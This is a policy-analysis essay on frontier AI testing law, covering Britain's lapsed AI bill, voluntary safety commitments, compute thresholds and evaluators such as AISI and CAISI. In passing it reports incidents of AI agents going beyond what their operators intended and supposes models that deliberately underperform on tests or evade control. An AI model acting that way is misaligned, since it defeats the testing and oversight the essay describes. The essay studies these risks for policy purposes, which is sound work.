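The bill never appeared. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and in June that Kyle now wanted a broader bill, also covering copyright, in the next session of Parliament. The official position did not change. An MP asked that summer whether the government would make testing before deployment mandatory. The junior technology minister, Feryal Clark, replied in a written answer that the government would bring forward AI legislation and "deliver on our manifesto commitment" (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Clark did not say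 whether the legislation would require testing.

The next parliamentary session opened on 13 May 2026 with a King's Speech that did not mention an AI bill. Parliament had by then banned making sexually explicit deepfakes, so the government had kept that part of the manifesto sentence but not the part about regulating the leading AI developers. Few people opposed the deepfake ban, whereas regulating the developers risked a quarrel with some of the world's richest companies and with the US government.

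Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, and in September the Guardian reported that the plans for legislation had lapsed. Meanwhile, pressure for a law was growing. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and found that no single body co-ordinated its regulation. The report is mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress, but this finding also matters for testing, because Britain had no obvious regulator to take on a new testing duty. On 16 September Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, wrote to the government about its approach. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", a promise that any later decision would be consistent with.

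Narayan announced a package of measures on 12 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would extend two pilots that had used AI to help find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. It would also "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, and "look at" how organisations could report near misses. Narayan said that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. The package gave the government no means of stopping a developer from releasing such a system.

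The same government's cyber bill is an example of a binding commitment. It toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and increases the fines for failing to comply. These duties apply to organisations that might be attacked, but AI developers have no comparable duty to test the models an attacker might use.

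Byrne's committee began taking evidence the day after Narayan's speech. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session in which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard from AISI and senior officials. It planned to judge the October proposals against what it heard.

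The committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth*, came out on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers could not easily dismiss the report as opposition politics. The committee praised AISI but noted that it is not a regulator. It said voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a developer disagree about safety. Most of the ten gaps it listed are legal duties and powers that do not exist.

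The committee didn't think a testing law would be enough. It suggested that Britain might need five approaches together: targeted legislation, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also admitted that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law.

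Burnham responded to much of this on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. A letter from AISI had warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham proposed four principles for a global agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent verification and the use of AI for good. In the transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that people at the labs, including Anthropic, were worried and thought intervention was needed.

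But the principles created no duties at home. The government asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out such duties for now, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed a law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that Reynolds thought it would be counter-productive to make independent testing before release a legal duty. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for such testing to become the norm.

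### Would a testing law cost Britain access?

Reynolds argues that the most advanced models come from abroad, that developers or their governments might keep them from a country that imposed its own rules, and that Britain would then have rules with nobody to regulate. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, also quotes Reynolds as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. That is true, but the business committee had not claimed that it was that easy.

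Developers give AISI early access to their models voluntarily and would lose little by ending it, whereas they would lose revenue if they stopped selling to British customers. Officials are worried about losing early access in particular, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Their fear is reasonable as long as the arrangement stays voluntary. If a law made testing a condition of sale, a developer that refused AISI a model could not sell that model in Britain. Byrne made a similar point in his reply to Reynolds, saying that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

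How developers would respond depends partly on how much the British market is worth to them. Britain has about 69 million people, compared with about 450 million in the European Union. Meta still withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple postponed several AI features there because of EU competition law. These cases give Reynolds some support, although neither company was objecting to a safety test, and both held back particular products rather than leaving the market.

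A single jurisdiction can legislate for frontier developers. California has done so, and a company that breaks its own published safety framework there faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But many of the leading developers are based in California and cannot easily leave. Neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act generally requires a government test before a model goes on sale, so nobody yet knows how developers would react to such a requirement. Reynolds may be right about the danger, but there is little evidence of how large it is.

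Britain had no frontier AI law when the United States blocked its testing, so staying voluntary did not protect its access. Butcher (2026) reported the reversal of that block in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Reynolds could answer that the episode shows how easily Washington can cut Britain off, and therefore how unwise it would be to provoke it. That is a good argument against a confrontational law, but it is also a reason to doubt any British testing commitment that relies on voluntary access, because a foreign government can prevent Britain from keeping it.

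Britain could also legislate without acting alone. An act could create the testing duty but bring it into force only once the United States or the EU had adopted something similar, though the duty might then never begin. The act could also accept another trusted institute's test in place of AISI's, or apply first to developers with substantial operations in Britain, such as London-based Google DeepMind. Any of these would lower the risk that Reynolds described and make the promise harder to drop.

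Labour knew in 2024 that most frontier developers were foreign. Since then, the models have become much more valuable and the American government has become more hostile to other countries' AI rules. The models' greater value creates the temptation Kydland and Prescott described, to abandon an earlier commitment. The increased American hostility is new information that might lead even a steadfast government to reconsider. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor influenced Labour, and a government will naturally emphasise the new information.

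### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Without a law, Britain depends on what companies have volunteered to do. Researchers have examined what the companies promised and how far they have shown that they kept those promises.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the promises in the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

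Those scores reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices. The study therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing new practices. The gap was largest in governance, where combining the best practices would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

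Much of the problem was vague wording. No company scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about steps as serious as pausing development. Some companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let them all lower their standards together. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. Vague or weak commitments limit what the Californian fines can achieve, because it is hard to show that a company broke its promises if it promised very little, and the law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less.

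SaferAI scored documents, so a company could score badly and still test its models carefully, or the reverse. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored sixteen companies' public disclosures using a detailed rubric based on eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. These included testing models before release and protecting their weights. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

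A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The study can't distinguish a company that broke its promise from one that kept it without publishing evidence. A government relying on the promise would have the same difficulty unless it could inspect the company.

Research on the chemical industry avoids this difficulty because it had data on what companies did. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical manufacturers' association created Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that its members had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members using records of toxic releases from several thousand plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting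 for each plant's size, its type of business and how harmful its chemicals were. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing the work.

Membership was not random, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of company that joined. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which compared plants that were alike in other respects. Members' plants had about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have had without membership. Both studies were possible only because a federal law made plants report their toxic releases every year. There is no equivalent public record of AI developers' tests and results,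 so Wang and colleagues had to score disclosure instead.

These studies give good reason to doubt a government testing commitment that relies on companies volunteering their models. They cannot show whether governments keep their own promises, because governments worry about voters and allies rather than customers and competitors. A government can also turn its promise into law whenever it has the votes, while a company usually cannot change the rules it operates under. Weak company compliance might push a government to legislate.

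Research on election pledges offers more direct and more encouraging evidence about governments. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Robert Thomson and colleagues examined over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. They found that parties in government keep many more promises than the public tends to assume, especially when one party governs alone with a majority. Labour has had such a majority since 2024, so on this evidence alone one would have expected its AI bill to pass. But most pledges do not threaten a country's supply of an imported technology. The manifesto gave no date for the AI law, and Labour has until the next election, due by August 2029, to pass one.

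## Thresholds: which models are covered and which results count as dangerous

A law that requires testing needs two thresholds. The coverage threshold determines which models or companies the law applies to. The result threshold is the test result at which a model counts as dangerous enough that someone must act. A developer needs to know whether the law applies before anyone has tested the model, so the coverage threshold usually depends on size or money rather than behaviour.

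A government can set one threshold without the other. Executive Order 14110 set only a coverage threshold, at 10²⁶ operations. In the Seoul commitments, each company promised to decide what level of risk it would not tolerate, but the commitments included no figure for determining which of its models were frontier models.

### Counting training compute

Most legislators have based coverage on training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts with a rule of thumb:

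> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token the model reads, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about an eighth of the American figure of 10²⁶. To reach the American figure, the same model would have to be trained on about 83 trillion tokens.

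Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time could be trained on 20 trillion tokens with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds. The formula also omits training after the main run, which the laws count. A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its main run would cross the American threshold if reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) added another 3 × 10²⁵.

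Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the "systemic risk" class, where duties are strictest. Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and can change the threshold without new legislation.

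The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but kept the 10²⁵ threshold. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, mainly postpones duties for high-risk AI systems and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. Euronews (2025) reported that when the Commission proposed the package, CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal had missed a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold.

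Three American states have settled on nearly identical definitions of a frontier model. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training by the developer. New York's RAISE Act began with a different definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definition almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*.

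All three laws add a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of California's requirements apply only to companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer above only the compute threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. It does not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which are the requirements that concern testing.

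| Law or proposal | Training compute | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest class | 10²⁵ (presumption) | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue, for most duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue, for most duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue, for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
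| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | $100 million in compute for the model | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | None | $5 million in compute for the model and $100 million for all models in a year | Bill at an early stage in mid-2026 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is the source for the Illinois start date, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* is the source for the details of the Michigan bill and SB 1047. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, would use the 10²⁶ figure nationally.

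### Revenue, spending and ability

A revenue test is easy to check against a company's accounts and spares small firms. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding the test by splitting itself up. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory funded by investors could train the most capable model in the world and avoid the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed the threshold. A lower threshold would narrow this gap, and an earlier draft of SB 53 used $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

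Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes the concern that companies may also try to keep their revenue just below the threshold. The leading developers earn too much to do this, so newcomers are more likely to try.

In a letter to President Trump, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute for frontier training in the past 12 months or had at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI products. The group argued that a threshold based on the model alone soon goes out of date, because a system's abilities come partly from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Covering developers also brings in their smaller models. CSIS thinks the Michigan bill's two spending tests were similarly meant to catch cheap models from big developers,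 such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million.

A threshold based on training spending goes out of date as training gets cheaper. It is also harder for outsiders to check than one based on revenue, because few developers publish what they spend on training.

Measured ability is closest to what governments care about. The AI Act's legal test is ultimately based on ability, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI develop a similar definition for the United States, based on the abilities relevant to the risks and updated regularly. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the testing law applies to it. A developer planning a training run cannot be sure how capable the model will be, and a developer that does not want to know can run fewer tests.

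### What compute misses

A fixed compute threshold gradually covers more models that nobody is worried about. No model had reached 10²⁶ operations when the Biden administration chose that figure. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group, of about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵, so it has the same problem sooner. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the strictest duties. The European Commission published it with a statement in which the lead drafters warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ within a few years.

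Meanwhile, more of the dangerous models fall below the threshold as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth of the American threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes this objection to the law's fixed number, though it otherwise favours the law's limited scope. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had raised a related concern that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

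Distillation makes this easier. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model learns much of the large one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's original act specifically covered distilled models, but the amendments removed the reference. CSIS thinks legislators probably realised that naming one technique would leave out any developed later.

Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous changes made by later training, even though the laws count that training toward the total. Fine-tuning that took 10²³ operations would add only 0.1% to the total for a 10²⁶ model, yet it might teach the model a dangerous skill or remove its safeguards. California also defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the full threshold amount of compute, so a company that modifies somebody else's published model using little compute seems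 to fall outside the law. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer questions, which no training threshold measures.

De Mooy adds that dangerous abilities increasingly come from systems of several models working together. AI agents can share memory, use each other's tools and pass permissions along, so one agent's mistake can spread. The law applies to each model separately. A hundred agents running on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations fall below the American threshold, whatever they can do as a group. De Mooy wants reviewers to assess such systems as a whole and to hold both the system's assembler and the model's developer responsible.

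Outsiders also struggle to check compute. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded 10²⁶: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. But the list did not include Claude Mythos Preview, which had alarmed the White House a month earlier. It was probably missing because outsiders lacked the information to estimate its compute, not because Anthropic had trained it with less than 10²⁶. Published counts are therefore a poor guide to how many models a law covers, and a regulator that relied on them would miss some of the most important ones.

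### Compute as a screen

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. They see compute as an easy first check for deciding which models need more demanding tests, and they don't claim that 10²⁶ operations make a model dangerous. Compute has two advantages that no test of ability has. Developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training, because they have to buy or rent the hardware, and they can't reach the threshold by accident.

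Whether this defence works depends on what happens to models above and below the threshold. If crossing it only means that somebody tests the model, covering a harmless model wastes some time and money. Missing a dangerous one is worse, so a good screen has a low threshold and a second way to catch dangerous models that fall below it. The EU's system works roughly like this. Its threshold is low, developers of unremarkable models can argue for an exemption, and the Commission can extend coverage to smaller models.

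The American states use training compute to determine which models their laws cover. California's law, SB 53, does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however well it performs, and nobody can designate it as covered. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but later amendments replaced this power with an annual report to the legislature recommending changes.

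The first report, from California's Department of Technology, is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Thresholds based on compute or revenue meet all three criteria better than thresholds based on ability. The criteria are sensible for a screen, but if the department follows them closely, it will probably keep a threshold that is easy to apply but increasingly unrelated to danger. New York's new AI office will also recommend updates in an annual report, starting in 2028.

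States would do better to keep the compute threshold and also let an official add a particular model, with published reasons, much as the Commission can. Companies would lose some certainty, but only those whose models had shown unusual ability would have much reason to worry.

### What a result threshold must state

A usable threshold for judging a model's test results specifies in advance which ability is being tested, which tasks are used, how much effort testers make to draw the ability out, and how much error is allowed. "The model must not be able to carry out serious cyberattacks" is too vague, because two competent testers could apply it to the same model and disagree.

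A threshold should specify who is using the model and what they could have done without it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes the thresholds for biological weapons that leading developers were using in late 2025. Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a good idea because, if models were compared with the tools available today, each new one would seem to add little to the one before, and the danger could grow without any model crossing the threshold. But neither company's wording specifies how much help is "significant" or "meaningful".

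The tasks let testers score the ability. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview did well on isolated hacking challenges, took over a simulated company network in only some attempts and failed on the industrial range. Whether it was "capable of cyberattacks" depends on which of these tasks the threshold uses. Most developers avoided specifying the tasks. Microsoft, for example, said that qualitative thresholds gave it flexibility while understanding of the risks was still developing. METR found that xAI and the coding start-up Magic relied much more on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but may be less closely related to real harm.

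The effort put into a test can greatly change the result. Effort includes the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools provided and whether the safeguards are on. If a model succeeds in 30% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time. A threshold defined only by whether the model "can" take over the network could therefore refer to either rate. Testers who make too little effort will underestimate the model's abilities, a problem known as under-elicitation. Only seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities.

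### How much a clean result proves

Policymakers are most likely to leave out the part of a threshold that states the allowed error. Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.058. The test therefore rules out success rates above about 6% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't show that the model can't do the task. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 50 attempts about 8% of the time, and an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

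If all *n* attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To get that upper limit down to 1%, testers need about 300 attempts without a success, and to get it down to 0.1% they need about 3,000. This is affordable for automated hacking tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy cost $50 in computing, and at that price 300 attempts would cost about $15,000. Running enough attempts is much harder in tests of biological uplift, where each one may involve a person working in a laboratory for weeks.

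Small samples also make results unreliable when a model's true success rate is near the threshold. Under the hypothetical pledge described earlier, a model fails the test, and action is required, if it takes over the network in three or more of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would have about a one in six chance of passing. A developer that could submit three slightly different versions of it would have a 42% chance of getting at least one through. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail about a third of the time. More attempts would reduce both kinds of error, and the pledge should also limit retests.

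The government then has to decide who bears the burden of proof when test results are uncertain. It could require action only when testers have shown that the success rate is above, say, 1%, or it could require the developer to show that the rate is below 1%. After 50 attempts with no successes, a model would pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so the choice of rule matters as much as the number. Even the stricter rule accounts only for chance variation, not for unrepresentative tasks, weak testers or a model that deliberately performs badly.

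### What governments have published

California's and New York's laws require large developers to describe how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. Neither law specifies which test results count as dangerous. An earlier draft of California's law, SB 53, would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their thresholds. The final version requires summaries of the risk assessments and their results, so readers may have to work out for themselves whether a model crossed a threshold.

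The state laws' definition of "catastrophic risk" is the closest they come to a public limit. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition sets a minimum level of harm but gives no probability, and it doesn't connect the harm to any test score.

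The federal government may have a result threshold for hacking, but the benchmark is classified. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) still considers the plan for a government benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. In Britain, AISI publishes scores without a pass mark, and the Commons business committee has called on the government to define the harms and the risks it would accept. Australia's November 2026 proposal also had no result threshold.

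The EU's Code of Practice gives companies more detailed rules for setting thresholds than the American state laws do, but still lets them choose the levels. A company that signs the safety chapter must divide each major risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that method. It must also add a safety margin to allow for tests that don't bring out the model's full capabilities, improvements after the test, and safeguards that fail. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

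Companies must set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far, which gives officials some warning. The EU's AI Office gets the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation, and later a detailed justification for releasing the model.

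These rules would expose a company that had no thresholds or had never tested against them, but would not stop a company from choosing lenient thresholds. The code doesn't say how large the safety margin must be, and a company may give its estimate of a risk as a word such as "moderate". Two companies could test equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions and both comply, unless the AI Office rejected one of the justifications.

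### Who should decide what risk is acceptable

The argument for letting companies set the thresholds is mainly that they understand their models best and that the science is changing too fast for officials to choose good numbers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey at the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Published thresholds let outsiders compare companies and let a state enforce what a company has promised.

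But knowing how dangerous a model is does not entitle a company to decide how much danger other people should accept. The developer earns the revenue from a release, while most of the people whom an attack would harm have no say. Competition makes this worse, because a company with a strict threshold may lose customers to one with a lenient threshold. SaferAI gave companies low scores for how they define their risk tolerance, which suggests that they have not done this well. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. This makes it clearer who within the company is answerable, but the company still chooses the level of risk.

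Governments already set such risk levels for other industries. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an industrial site's risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year. The American state laws use almost the same number of casualties but leave out the probability. A legislature could add a probability limit without knowing how AI models work.

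Turning that probability into a test score is much harder. Suppose 20 groups a year would try to carry out a mass-casualty attack with a model's help. To keep the added risk below 1 in 5,000, the model could raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a single success to demonstrate a rate that low. The figure of 20 groups is also a guess. Evaluators therefore have to combine test results with evidence about attackers and safeguards, and reasonable experts will disagree about the assumptions.

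This work suits a division between ministers and an independent evaluator, as with inflation targets. Ministers would decide which harm counts and what probability of it is acceptable. The evaluator would translate those decisions into tasks and scores, publish its assumptions and revise them as the evidence changes. Companies can propose thresholds, as they do under the EU code, but an official should have to approve them. Politicians may be reluctant to endorse a number of acceptable deaths, but publishing it before a particular model exists would make it harder for them to relax it unnoticed.

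## Evaluators: who tests, with what access and independence

Two evaluators can reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one attempts a task ten times and the other a thousand, so it matters who does the testing. Outsiders also need to know who the evaluator is so they know whom to blame if no test takes place. Australia's November 2026 proposal names no evaluator. If a dangerous model were released untested, the company could say that nobody had asked to test it, and each agency could say that testing was another agency's responsibility.

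Naming an evaluator is not enough, because a government could give the job to two officials with no budget, or to a consultancy that the developer pays, and still keep its promise.

### What an evaluator needs

Competence is the ability to design tests that would reveal a danger, to get the best performance out of a model, and to contain the model during testing. The Commons business committee can question OpenAI's representatives and has nothing to gain from a favourable answer, but it lacks this competence and cannot run a cyber range. Containment is difficult even for specialists. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that AISI itself reported one of the summer's incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended.

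An evaluator is independent if its income, its staff's careers and its future work do not depend on the result. A developer's own safety team lacks independence, however honest its members are, because a bad finding costs their employer money. Independence from ministers also matters, since a government trying to attract AI investment may not want bad news about an investor.

Evaluators need enough resources, meaning people, money and computers, to test every covered model in time. The EU is short of them. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and its first requests for information went to more than 30 companies. That is roughly one member of staff per company, and some of the companies release several models a year.

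AISI has no right of access, meaning a legal power to make an unwilling developer provide a model in the form a test requires.

Strength in one of these areas only partly makes up for weakness in another. A well-funded, skilled evaluator without access can still test models sold to the public. Testing by an unskilled evaluator with access may be worse than no testing, because the evaluator will find nothing and the developer can then advertise the result.

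### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI's main strength is competence. It had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a written answer by Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They add that several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. In 2025 AISI's website listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. AISI pays less than the AI companies but has recruited well, and several of its senior people came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience helps with competence, but some of them may want to go back, which could make them less independent.

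AISI's weakness is that it has no guaranteed access to models. In late September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice in a month. The White House had asked the companies to wait until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take that access for granted. Only legislation could give AISI a right to the models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* recorded an earlier government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, but the government has let that plan lapse along with the AI bill.

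Outsiders often cannot tell which models AISI has tested. In January 2026 an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests, because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that AISI aims to publish results where it can. Developers might stop volunteering models if AISI revealed what they were working on, but the MP asked about models already on sale. A yes or no would have shown which companies had refused without disclosing any unreleased product. Without that answer, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that refused from one whose test AISI has not published.

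Parliament has had trouble getting answers as well. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director on 7 September that AISI had left the committee's July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date during a recess, when members would be away. AISI did give evidence at the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's hearing in October, so this may have been just poor scheduling. The delay still matters because a committee of MPs is one of the few bodies outside government that can ask AISI what it has been doing.

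AISI also advises developers on how to fix the weaknesses it finds, and may later test the fix. People tend to be lenient about work they helped to design, a problem accountants call a self-review threat. Few people would want AISI to stop advising, since fixing models is much of the point of testing them. A sensible precaution would be to have different staff test the fix.

### CAISI and the National Security Agency

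The American centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), also relies on agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing them. It also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. This total is not comparable with AISI's, because AISI counts models and CAISI may have evaluated one model several times. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

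CAISI can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. It has evaluated several from China, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But it assessed GLM-5.2 after the model's release on 16 June, by which time the weights could no longer be recalled.

CAISI's independence is open to question because of its other duties. NIST says the centre's mandate is to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but also to be the industry's main contact in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. A damning report on an American model would give foreign regulators an argument for regulating it, so CAISI has a reason to soften its results, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted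 and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought promotion was interfering with regulation.

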